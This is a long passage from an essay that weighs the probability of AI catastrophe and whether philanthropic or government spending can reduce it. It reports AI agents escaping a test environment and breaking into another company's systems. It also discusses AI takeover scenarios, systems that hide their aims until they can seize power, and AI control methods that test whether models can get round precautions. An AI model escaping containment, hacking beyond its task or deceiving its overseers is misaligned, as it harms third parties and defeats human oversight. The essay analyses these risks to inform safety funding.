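The number of steps can also affect the answer. Someone who is reluctant to give any step more than 90% can't reach a total above 53% with six steps, or above 12% with twenty. Carlsmith reworked his argument into three steps and again got about 5%, but he was so used to thinking in terms of six that he didn't consider it much of a test.

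Finally, Carlsmith's total leaves out other routes to catastrophe. For example, a dictator could use perfectly obedient AI to subjugate everyone else. Carlsmith would also add a percentage point or two for cases where AI seizes power without all six steps being true. His 5% is therefore a lower bound on the risk of AI catastrophe by 2070, provided the six estimates aren't too high.

### Bates's 1.6%

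The health economist Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that even people who multiply the probabilities carefully tend to overestimate the risk, because they use a single figure for steps they are very unsure about. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's steps to ask about catastrophe from out-of-control AI at any date, assuming that someone builds AGI. The average answers to the six questions multiply to 18.7%.

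Bates then ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each time, he picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers, treating the result as the risk in a world we might live in. In about half of these worlds the risk was below 3%, and in about 5% of them it was 50% or more. His headline figure was 1.6%.

The results cluster at the low end because one low answer lowers the whole product and no later answer can raise it. If four steps are at 60% and the fifth is at 10%, the product is about 1%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves it there.

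All of this is compatible with a much higher overall risk. Suppose there are 1,000 planets like Earth, in five equal groups, and the risk of an AI catastrophe on each planet is 0.1% in the first group, 0.5% in the second, 2% in the third, 10% in the fourth and 50% in the fifth. The median, or middle value, is 2%, but the mean, or ordinary average, is 12.5%. Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean. The geometric mean of these five values is the fifth root of their product, or 2.2%.

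On average, about 125 of the 1,000 planets will suffer a catastrophe, and 100 of those will be in the worst group. So someone who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on faces a risk of 12.5%, even though most planets are much safer. A donor who chooses by expected value should use the mean, because the other two averages give the wrong number of catastrophes (the median gives 20).

The simple average in Bates's simulation should be close to the original 18.7%, because the average product of independent random draws equals the product of their averages. Bates puts it at perhaps 15%. The fall to 1.6% therefore comes mostly from using a different kind of average.

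The argument for a geometric mean is stronger when the numbers are rival guesses at the same quantity, because it stops a few very high guesses from dominating the result. But Bates interprets the spread as a range of worlds we might live in, and a donor who accepts that interpretation needs the ordinary mean.

The spread still matters if a grant works better in some worlds than in others. A grant that cut the risk by a tenth on all 1,000 planets would prevent about 12.5 catastrophes. If nothing could help the planets in the worst group, the same grant would prevent only 2.5. Bates wants funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. He thinks the best question to study is whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take over. Respondents who called themselves experts put the chance that containment would fail at 76% on average, compared with 57% among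 all respondents.

Bates admits that his method is "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. His simulation can combine one person's optimism about containment with another's pessimism about alignment, even if the two questions depend on the same facts. He also doesn't think a low figure is a reason to stop funding. He says most work that was cost-effective before his essay will still be cost-effective after it, and he would think very hard before donating bone marrow if the operation had a 1.6% chance of killing him.

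### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Someone who argues for a low mean needs a reason to think high-risk worlds are very unlikely. One possible reason is that AI progress will slow before AI becomes powerful enough to threaten everyone. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) criticises the idea that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

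He examines a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of progress equals the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. If AI does the work, effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If difficulty stays constant, progress is proportional to I and intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty falls as 1/I, progress is proportional to I². In Bostrom's version, intelligence then grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

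Thorstad thinks discoveries are much more likely to get harder, because researchers make the easy ones first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also expects bottlenecks. If an AI system could speed up nine-tenths of the work needed to improve it, but the last tenth still took as long as before, the whole process could never run more than ten times faster.

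But even a tenfold speed-up would be alarming, since it would fit a decade of progress into a year. Chips also kept improving at roughly the same rate while research productivity fell, because companies kept adding researchers and money. An AI company could add researchers by running more copies of its model, and Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns don't limit how much research AI can supply. The outcome therefore depends on whether that supply grows faster than the problems get harder. We can't tell from the history of drugs and chips, because humans did that research.

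Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings. Chess ratings are logarithmic, however, so linear gains are less reassuring than they sound. A lead of 400 points makes the stronger player a ten-to-one favourite, and a lead of 800 points a hundred-to-one favourite. But this reply doesn't work for weather prediction, where the survey he cites, by Thompson and colleagues, also found linear gains from exponential increases in computing power.

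The larger difficulty is that Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, as Thorstad acknowledges. He replies that without one, people would have more time to react, and AI systems would have to take over by ordinary means such as hacking, money and persuasion. He doubts these would be enough, since even someone who used every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fail to cause an existential catastrophe.

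A nuclear weapon can't adapt to the survivors' defences, though, while an AI system could copy itself, or behave well for years until it had a good chance of success. Still, Thorstad is right that Carlsmith never shows in detail how these abilities would lead to permanent control over everyone. A reader persuaded by this objection might cut the probability of the fifth step from 40% to 4%, which would lower the total to 0.5%. If losing power is as bad as extinction, a $10 million grant that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk would match a health charity at half that total, 0.25%.

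### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to put a probability on AI catastrophe, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* they predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after the first central power station, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. They expect that organisations will have to make similar changes for AI, however quickly the underlying methods improve.

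Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease. Failures like this make buyers cautious and lead to regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so they expect people to have many chances to keep it under control without a technical breakthrough. If they are right, the estimates for Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth steps should all be lower.

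The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect much faster change, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most eager users set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but in one survey 76% of doctors said they had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospital to adopt it. This is good evidence that adoption is rapid but weak evidence that people are losing control, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides the treatment.

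The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument about AI companies. They are lightly regulated, know how to use AI, and can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready. In 2025, the group expected AI to start improving itself in this way within two to ten years. AI could then become far more capable inside a few companies before the rest of the economy had adapted to earlier versions. The group agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that progress would be continuous, but argues that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast. Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

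Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome. Even if they are right about it, the mean risk could still be high, just as most of the 1,000 planets are fairly safe although 125 of them suffer a disaster. A donor also needs to know how likely AI is to turn out not to be a normal technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a figure for that.

### What new evidence can change

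Rapid progress in AI is relevant mostly to Carlsmith's first two steps. Someone who now regards both as certain, but keeps his other estimates, gets a total of 10% instead of 5%. To reach a much higher total, they would also have to be more pessimistic about whether people can make AI safe or contain it.

The AI Futures Project cites a claim by Microsoft's chief executive that AI was writing 30% of the company's code in 2025. A rising share is evidence that powerful systems will arrive sooner, but it doesn't show that AI can sustain its own progress. If each improvement in AI enables a further one that is half as large, all the later improvements together will only equal the first, and progress will stall unless people keep contributing. Progress accelerates by itself only if each improvement leads to a larger one. A company could automate most of its programming without reaching that point,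 especially if its researchers still had to choose the experiments or wait for computers to run them.

We learn more about the third step from incidents in which AI systems misbehave. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, its developers have built something capable that acts in ways they didn't intend, and their precautions have failed. Such a break-in also counts against the view that the risks arise mainly at deployment, because the agent was still being tested. But Carlsmith's argument requires agents that seek lasting power over people. An agent that breaks in to get a better score on its test isn't doing that, though it may be dangerous. If the companies involved find the agent and shut it down, they have shown only that they can contain that agent, while the fifth step concerns much more capable ones.

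An incident can also make later steps less likely. Carlsmith expects early failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and better safety practices, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. He worries that these responses will come too late if AI improves very quickly, or that companies will resist safety measures that put them at a disadvantage. Suppose an incident persuades someone to raise their probability for the third step from 40% to 60%, but they expect the response to lower the probability of the fourth from 65% to 45%. Their overall probability is still about 5%. If they expect no response, it rises to almost 8%.

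## Whether money can reduce the risk

A donor could believe that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% and still have no reason to fund safety work, if the work doesn't lower the risk. The argument for funding therefore depends on tractability, which we can define as the proportional fall in risk divided by the proportional rise in spending:

T = (Δp ÷ p) ÷ (ΔS ÷ S).

Here p is the probability of catastrophe, S is current spending to prevent it, and Δp is the fall in p from spending an extra ΔS. If 10% more spending lowers the risk from 5% to 4.95%, the risk has fallen by a hundredth of its size, and T is 0.1.

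80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, asks a similar question about what fraction of the remaining problem people would solve if they doubled their effort. Sadoff, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, reports that in 2018 the organisation's answer for AI was only 1%, and argues that such a small effect should make effective altruists reconsider the cause. But solving 1% of a large problem can still do a lot of good. If doubling today's spending of roughly $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk, a $10 million grant would remove about 0.01% of it. By the earlier calculation, that grant would be expected to save more lives than the same amount given to a health charity that saves a life for every $5,000, as long as the risk is above 0.25%.

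The 1% is a guess, though, and it may be out of date. Sadoff says the field had about $9 million in 2018, and Coefficient Giving alone now expects to spend more than a hundred times that in a year. Even if doubling the field's funding still removes 1% of the risk, it now costs a hundred times as much. If doubling would remove only a hundredth of 1%, a $10 million grant would remove a millionth of the risk, and the health charity would do more good unless the risk is above 25%.

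Nobody can measure T directly, but it can be high enough only if four conditions hold. There has to be useful work to pay for, and funders have to be able to recognise it. The work also has to be something nobody would have done without the grant, and it mustn't make a catastrophe more likely.

### Whether there is useful work to pay for

When philanthropists began funding AI safety, researchers had no AI systems that could deceive anyone, so they mostly had to reason about what such systems might do. Now they can take a model that lies to its users, try to fix it, and measure how often it still lies.

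In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI systems as automated researchers, which proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the model's general abilities. They also worked on a test that the automated researchers hadn't trained for, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the automated researchers with ideas from experienced humans didn't improve the results.

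This is good evidence that researchers can make progress on alignment, but weaker evidence that the progress lowers the risk of catastrophe, because public tests could already measure all ten failures. Carlsmith's argument is about systems that behave well until they have a chance to take power, and a system hiding its aims might pass all of these tests. A model 4.7 times larger may also be much less capable than the systems he has in mind. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that researchers have already described well.

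Researchers also study what to do if alignment fails. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds, works on "AI control", which means limiting the damage an AI system can do even if it is trying to do harm. For example, developers might use a weaker model they trust to check the work of a stronger one they don't. Researchers can test such precautions by telling a model to get round them. These tests can reveal weak precautions, but even if today's model fails to get round them, a more capable one might succeed.

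### How funders judge what they can't observe

A charity that gives out malaria nets can compare child deaths in villages with and without nets. Nobody can make this comparison for extinction, because there is only one world and nobody will be able to point to the catastrophe that a grant prevented. Funders have to use intermediate signs of progress, such as papers, test scores, the number of people entering the field, and expert opinion.

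Paper counts, filled training places and adoption by companies can each mislead funders. A research group may publish many papers on a problem that turns out not to matter. A training programme may fill all its places, but its best graduates may then take jobs making AI more capable. A company may adopt a safety method because it makes the product more pleasant to use, in which case the company would probably have paid for the research itself.

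A model can do better on a safety test just because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) ranked 26 chat models by general capability, using 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared this ranking with the models' rankings on tests that researchers use to measure safety. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a test of conversation that people have used to measure alignment, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. These two tests were about as closely correlated with general capability as the capability tests were with one another (67.5% on average).

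A funder who paid for higher scores on such tests could be paying for improvements that would happen anyway as companies trained larger models. The link between scores and capability isn't very surprising for these two tests, since people tend to prefer answers from more capable models. But Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety tests would have this problem, and they warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good. The objection applies less to the results from automated researchers, because their methods reduced the failures without making the models more capable in general.

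The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, commissioned models to compare fieldbuilding programmes by a single measure, the quality-adjusted research year, which is roughly a year of a scientist's work adjusted for its quality. The modellers estimate how many more research years will happen with a programme than without it, and divide that number by the programme's cost. The table shows their estimates for four programmes aimed at professionals, one of them hypothetical. NeurIPS is a large machine learning conference.

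| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Cost per research year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest to detect hidden faults in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | $2,500 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | about $310 |
| Hypothetical prize for research on making AI averse to power | $50,000 | 490 | about $100 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | about $35 |

By these estimates, a party at a conference is about 70 times as cost-effective as a research contest. The party may well be a good use of $5,200, but spending $10 million on parties would not produce almost 300,000 years of research, because the same people would keep attending. The figures are averages for one event, and a large funder needs to know how much the next event would add.

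The inputs are also weak. A companion model, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, warns that the modellers mostly filled in their assumptions second-hand "following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted them to be consistent. They present the models as a starting point for discussion, which is reasonable, since someone who disagrees can change an input and see how the results change. But they measured benefits only in research years, because turning research into a reduction in existential risk would have required much stronger assumptions, which a donor comparing AI safety with malaria nets still has to make.

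### How one funder changed his mind

Because so little can be measured, a grant usually depends on somebody's judgement. Holden Karnofsky (2012), a co-founder of GiveWell, explained at length why it wouldn't recommend the Singularity Institute, a small charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. Within five years he was leading a foundation that funded the institute.

The institute hoped to develop a theory for building "Friendly" AI, whose goals would be in harmony with human ones. Karnofsky thought that switching on an all-powerful AI designed this way would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

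He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Unlike an agent, a tool doesn't act on its own conclusions. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. He expected that advanced AI could also work as a tool, and thought it could help people work out how to build a safe agent. He also thought specialised AI might change the world so much before superintelligence arrived that any earlier theory would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

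Karnofsky wasn't reassured by the organisation itself, which had few impressive achievements or endorsements. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its budget for the year. He concluded that its work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect would be to increase the risk by encouraging people to build agents. But he thought reducing existential risk was a promising cause, and suggested that donors who agreed could put their money in a fund until better organisations appeared.

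Karnofsky had gone from sceptic to advocate by the time he wrote *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). The most important change was in how he explained the lack of endorsements. In 2012 he had assumed that experts had good reasons for ignoring the institute but hadn't bothered to state them. His best guess at those reasons was that the experts had noticed the difference between tools and agents.

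Karnofsky then moved to San Francisco and met people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have any concrete reason to dismiss the risk. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made arguments similar to the institute's. Instead, the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* records that Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined didn't exist.

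He also became less confident that AI would remain a tool. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for successful actions, seemed to make agents easier to build than he had thought. Deep learning made it harder to see how a system reached its conclusions. AI companies now build agents that act on their own for hours, which supports his change of view.

The reasons about experts are less helpful to a donor. If no expert has a good rebuttal, the risk deserves to be taken seriously, but it doesn't follow that a particular charity can reduce it. These reasons also don't address his worry that an argument for an AI system's safety could contain a mistake that nobody finds until the system is running. And he drew opposite conclusions from the experts' silence four years apart. He had better information the second time, but another funder could easily make the mistake he made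 in 2012, or the opposite one.

He also became less pessimistic about projects that couldn't proceed by trial and error. His staff looked at 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and he found that many had involved less trial and error than he expected. He was impressed as well by research institutions such as Bell Labs, which produced a great deal of value with little competition or accountability, and by scientists who had reached correct conclusions from few facts.

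A list of claimed successes can't show how often similar projects fail. Open Philanthropy anticipates this objection in its account and replies that a very small number of large foundations were behind many of the successes, so those foundations were probably not just lucky. But even if that is right, those foundations could see that they had succeeded, which funders of work on AI risk may not be able to do.

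Karnofsky still thought that people with little time to investigate could reasonably support GiveWell's top charities, and he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind. The Singularity Institute had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and, in his opinion, become better run. In October 2017 it received a grant of $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017).

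### Betting on a few successes

Advocates of funding can accept that most grants will achieve nothing. Open Philanthropy called its approach "hits-based giving", meaning that it backed projects with a small chance of a very large effect. If nine out of ten $10 million grants do nothing and the other removes a thousandth of the risk, the average reduction is still one ten-thousandth per grant.

Venture capitalists invest in a similar way, but they find out which companies succeeded and can learn from that. An AI safety funder may never know whether any of the ten grants succeeded. A funder who expects most grants to fail can also explain away any number of failures, so it helps to define failure in advance.

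The advocates reasonably reply to the demand for trials that many worthwhile projects can't have one. Engineers, for example, choose a nuclear reactor's containment building by testing the parts and using physics to predict how the whole will behave, rather than by comparing designs in real meltdowns. AI safety researchers can test parts too, but they have no equally reliable theory for predicting how the whole will behave. The reply is therefore good enough to defend funding the research, but funders can't use it to estimate how much risk the research removes.

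### What outside money adds

AI companies have commercial reasons to make AI controllable, since customers don't want a chatbot that lies to them or an agent that deletes their files. If a company would have done a piece of research anyway, a grant for it adds very little. If the grant only produces the result a year earlier, the benefit is one extra year of using that result, which could still matter if AI is advancing quickly.

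AI companies have the strongest commercial incentive to fix failures that customers notice. They have less incentive to fix failures that would appear only in much more capable systems, or that would mainly harm people who aren't customers. They also have little reason to publish evidence that their own products are dangerous, or to campaign for rules that would slow them down. Outside money probably adds the most in these areas, and in training people any company or government can hire.

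One example came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an enclosed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in outside analysts, including Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, who spent six days on site with two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* notes that Redwood's money had come from Coefficient Giving. Berger defended the arrangement, saying of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

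Philanthropy had paid for an independent team with the right skills to be ready when something went wrong, which a company might not have done. But OpenAI decided whom to let in, and without Redwood it could have asked someone else. So the grant made the investigation better or more independent, but an investigation might have happened without it. A government could compel a company to admit inspectors, although Berger told Smith that the American and British AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

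A grant can also move people between safety jobs without adding anyone to the field. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and in 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders. The safety field gains a researcher if a founder leaves a job making AI more capable, but if the founder leaves a company's safety team, the field gains only as much as the new work improves on the old. The company may also lose someone who could object to a dangerous release.

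### Grants that may have made things worse

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. As part of the deal, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. The foundation wrote that the case for the grant depended mainly on this partnership and less on what OpenAI would do with the money. It reasoned that if powerful AI arrived sooner than expected, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on safety.

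The prediction about OpenAI's importance was correct, but critics had doubts about the grant from the start. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI valued the foundation's endorsement more than its money. The foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These relationships don't show that the grant was a mistake, but they matter when a funder has to rely on judgement.

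Later critics made the more serious complaint that OpenAI's success had sped up AI development and drawn other companies into the race, leaving less time to make AI safe. If the grant contributed to this, it may have increased the risk it was meant to reduce.

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. He added that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions, and that no philanthropist can avoid all unintended consequences.

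Other defenders say that OpenAI would have existed without the grant and would probably have looked for investors sooner. They may be right, since $30 million is little compared with what OpenAI raised later. Critics answer that the money could have paid for experiments when OpenAI was still small, or saved it from accepting worse terms elsewhere. The benefits are also uncertain. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to concrete changes in what OpenAI did, but boards work in private, so outsiders still can't tell. Years later the board tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and failed, so a seat on it may have given the foundation less control than it hoped.

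Safety research can have the same side effect without any grant to an AI company. Christiano, Amodei and others helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. They hoped to make AI systems follow human intentions that are hard to write down as rules. The method later helped OpenAI turn language models that often rambled into ChatGPT, a product that millions of people wanted. Ren and colleagues point out that people prefer more capable assistants, so training a model to satisfy those preferences can also make it more capable.

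Researchers can't easily avoid this by working only on methods that nobody would want in a product. If a safety method made models worse, companies would have a reason not to use it. A method that makes safe systems cheaper and more useful directly reduces the danger in Carlsmith's third step, which is that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones. Whether such a method helps overall depends on how much safety it adds and how much it speeds up AI, and people who know the research well disagree about both.

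A donor should subtract a grant's expected harm from its expected benefit. Suppose a grant has a 30% chance of removing one ten-thousandth of the risk, a 60% chance of doing nothing, and a 10% chance of adding one ten-thousandth. On average it removes a fifth of a ten-thousandth, so the risk would have to be five times as high to justify it as to justify a grant certain to remove one ten-thousandth. If the possible harm were three times as large as the possible benefit, the average effect would be zero. Grants that study how models work are probably safer than grants that help build them, but giving more money won't help a donor who can't tell whether a grant will raise or lower the risk.

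### How much the field can use, and when

Even if the best projects work, there may be too few to use a billion dollars a year. Coefficient Giving is limited more by staff time than by money. It is hiring, it now usually needs only one person besides the main investigator to approve a grant, and it encourages grantees to ask for larger budgets. It plans to give Redwood more than $70 million over two years, roughly twice the November 2025 grant.

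Larger budgets don't always produce proportionally more research, because some of the money will go on higher salaries to compete for talented people. If a field has 1,000 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year, doubling its budget to $400 million would pay for 2,000 researchers at the old salary. But if competition raises the cost of each researcher to $300,000, the same budget would pay for only about 1,330, a third more than before. Higher pay may still be worthwhile if it attracts people who would otherwise be making AI more capable.

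Spending on computing power is less limited by the supply of people, especially if AI systems can do some of the research. Chen and colleagues think such automation may soon be practical for failures that researchers understand well. People would still have to decide which failures to look for and check that the AI systems hadn't improved the scores without fixing the problem.

An outside donor may also find opportunities that the largest funder has passed over. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, because it wants to concentrate on its most important bets. A small donor who knows a field could fund some of the good proposals it refuses. But a donor who doesn't know the field can't easily tell a good proposal that Coefficient Giving had no time for from one it investigated and rejected.

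All this might be a reason to wait until the field has grown, but that depends on how likely AI is to make later grants useless in the meantime, for example because a catastrophe has already happened or the important decisions are over. A donor who invested $100 at 7% a year would have about $114 to give after two years. If grants did as much good then as now, waiting would be better unless the chance of their becoming useless was more than about 13%. If two years of research also let the donor choose grants that did 50% more good per dollar, that threshold would rise to about 42%.

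Coefficient Giving's reply, that organisations need time to hire and plan, changes this calculation. The summer programme that began with five fellows in 2019 couldn't have trained 100 in its first year with any amount of money. If nobody funds such programmes now, a donor in two years will have fewer trained people to fund, so the quality of later grants depends partly on grants made today. This favours paying now for training, new organisations and research that takes years. It is a weaker reason to rush funding for work that could start at short notice, such as buying computing time for automated researchers. These systems may be more capable and cheaper in two years, though waiting helps only if people still have time to use them.

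## What the risk is worth to people alive today

If money can lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, a government still has to decide how much the reduction is worth. It makes similar decisions all the time, such as whether a crash barrier that might prevent one death every ten years is worth its price.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists make these comparisons with the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. The value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million, although no one has agreed to accept certain death for that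 sum.

Economists estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death by asking them or by observing their choices. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, they value a statistical life at $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, gives a figure of $14.2 million for 2025. Officials multiply such a figure by the number of deaths they expect a policy to prevent, and the policy passes a cost-benefit test if its total benefits exceed its costs.

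Governments don't apply the test consistently. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to OPB's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the agency considered its past valuations too uncertain. Scientists know far more about deaths from air pollution than about AI catastrophe, so by that standard no agency could put a dollar value on reducing AI risk either. But officials can easily end up treating benefits as zero when only the costs have a dollar value.

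### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US government would spend far more on preventing catastrophes if it applied its usual test to them. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% in the next decade if the risk stays constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in that decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

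Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear agreements and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the package would save at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation was using, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

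Governments give future benefits less weight than present ones. Shulman and Thornley discount at 7% a year and assume that all the benefits arrive at the end of the decade, which reduces their value to $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if benefits to future generations are ignored. The benefits are more than 20 times the costs if the package reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate, and if they value each life at $11.8 million and discount at 3%.

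Everything here depends on the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which they judge plausible but don't derive. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and say that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but isn't evidence for it.

Most of the package's money goes to pandemic measures and only up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance, so the whole package could pass even if the AI work were useless. To pass on its own with the same cautious values, $10 billion for AI would have to lower the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. Ord's estimate for AI is 10% over a century, or about 1% per decade, so the money would have to remove about 0.15% of that risk. The tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is only about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly,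 so the money would have to remove nearly 2% of that risk, even allowing for extinction killing everyone.

Shulman and Thornley put spending on AI risk at less than $100 million a year and expected governments to find plenty of cheap opportunities. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to spend ten times that, so some of the cheapest opportunities have probably been funded already. A government that funds projects costing up to $7 million per life saved also applies a much easier test than a donor who could save a life through a health charity for a few thousand dollars.

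### What a democracy can accept

Shulman and Thornley wrote their chapter partly for supporters of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral reason, or the main one, for choosing between actions. Longtermists often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent enormous numbers of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think governments can't base policy on this argument, because many citizens reject its premise and it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

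For example, a government that accepted it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology that posed even a very small risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents were permanently cut off from the world and trained to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley expect the government to lose most citizens' support, so no democracy could sustain the policy.

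They also think the extra sacrifices would achieve little, because the best ways to reduce existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and later measures have less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the chance of an outbreak, and wastewater monitoring might halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the second would remove only another quarter of a point.

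This argument works only if the cheap measures do most of the good. If making AI safe cost trillions of dollars, a longtermist government might pay and an ordinary one might not. The argument also doesn't justify refuges for a few survivors, since they would do little for most people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges according to how much citizens are willing to give for moral reasons. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the budget would be $1.65 billion a year.

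A government does need its citizens' consent, but that doesn't make longtermism false or stop a private foundation from acting on it.

### Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley test one package. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) tries to work out how much a country should spend in total. He imagines a typical person who divides their income between consumption and safety. In his model, AI is coming in any case, and the risk of extinction arrives once, after about ten years. If humanity survives, the person enjoys the rest of their life. In the main version, nobody cares about future generations.

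The risk falls with spending according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Here x is spending per person, N is the number of people, and δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. The fraction φ is the part of the risk that spending could ever remove, and α is how effectively spending removes it. Because α is hard to picture, Jones sets it by choosing ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. In his baseline, δ₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are one half, so no amount of spending can get the risk below 0.5%. Spending one year's GDP lowers it from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second lowers it to 0.625%.

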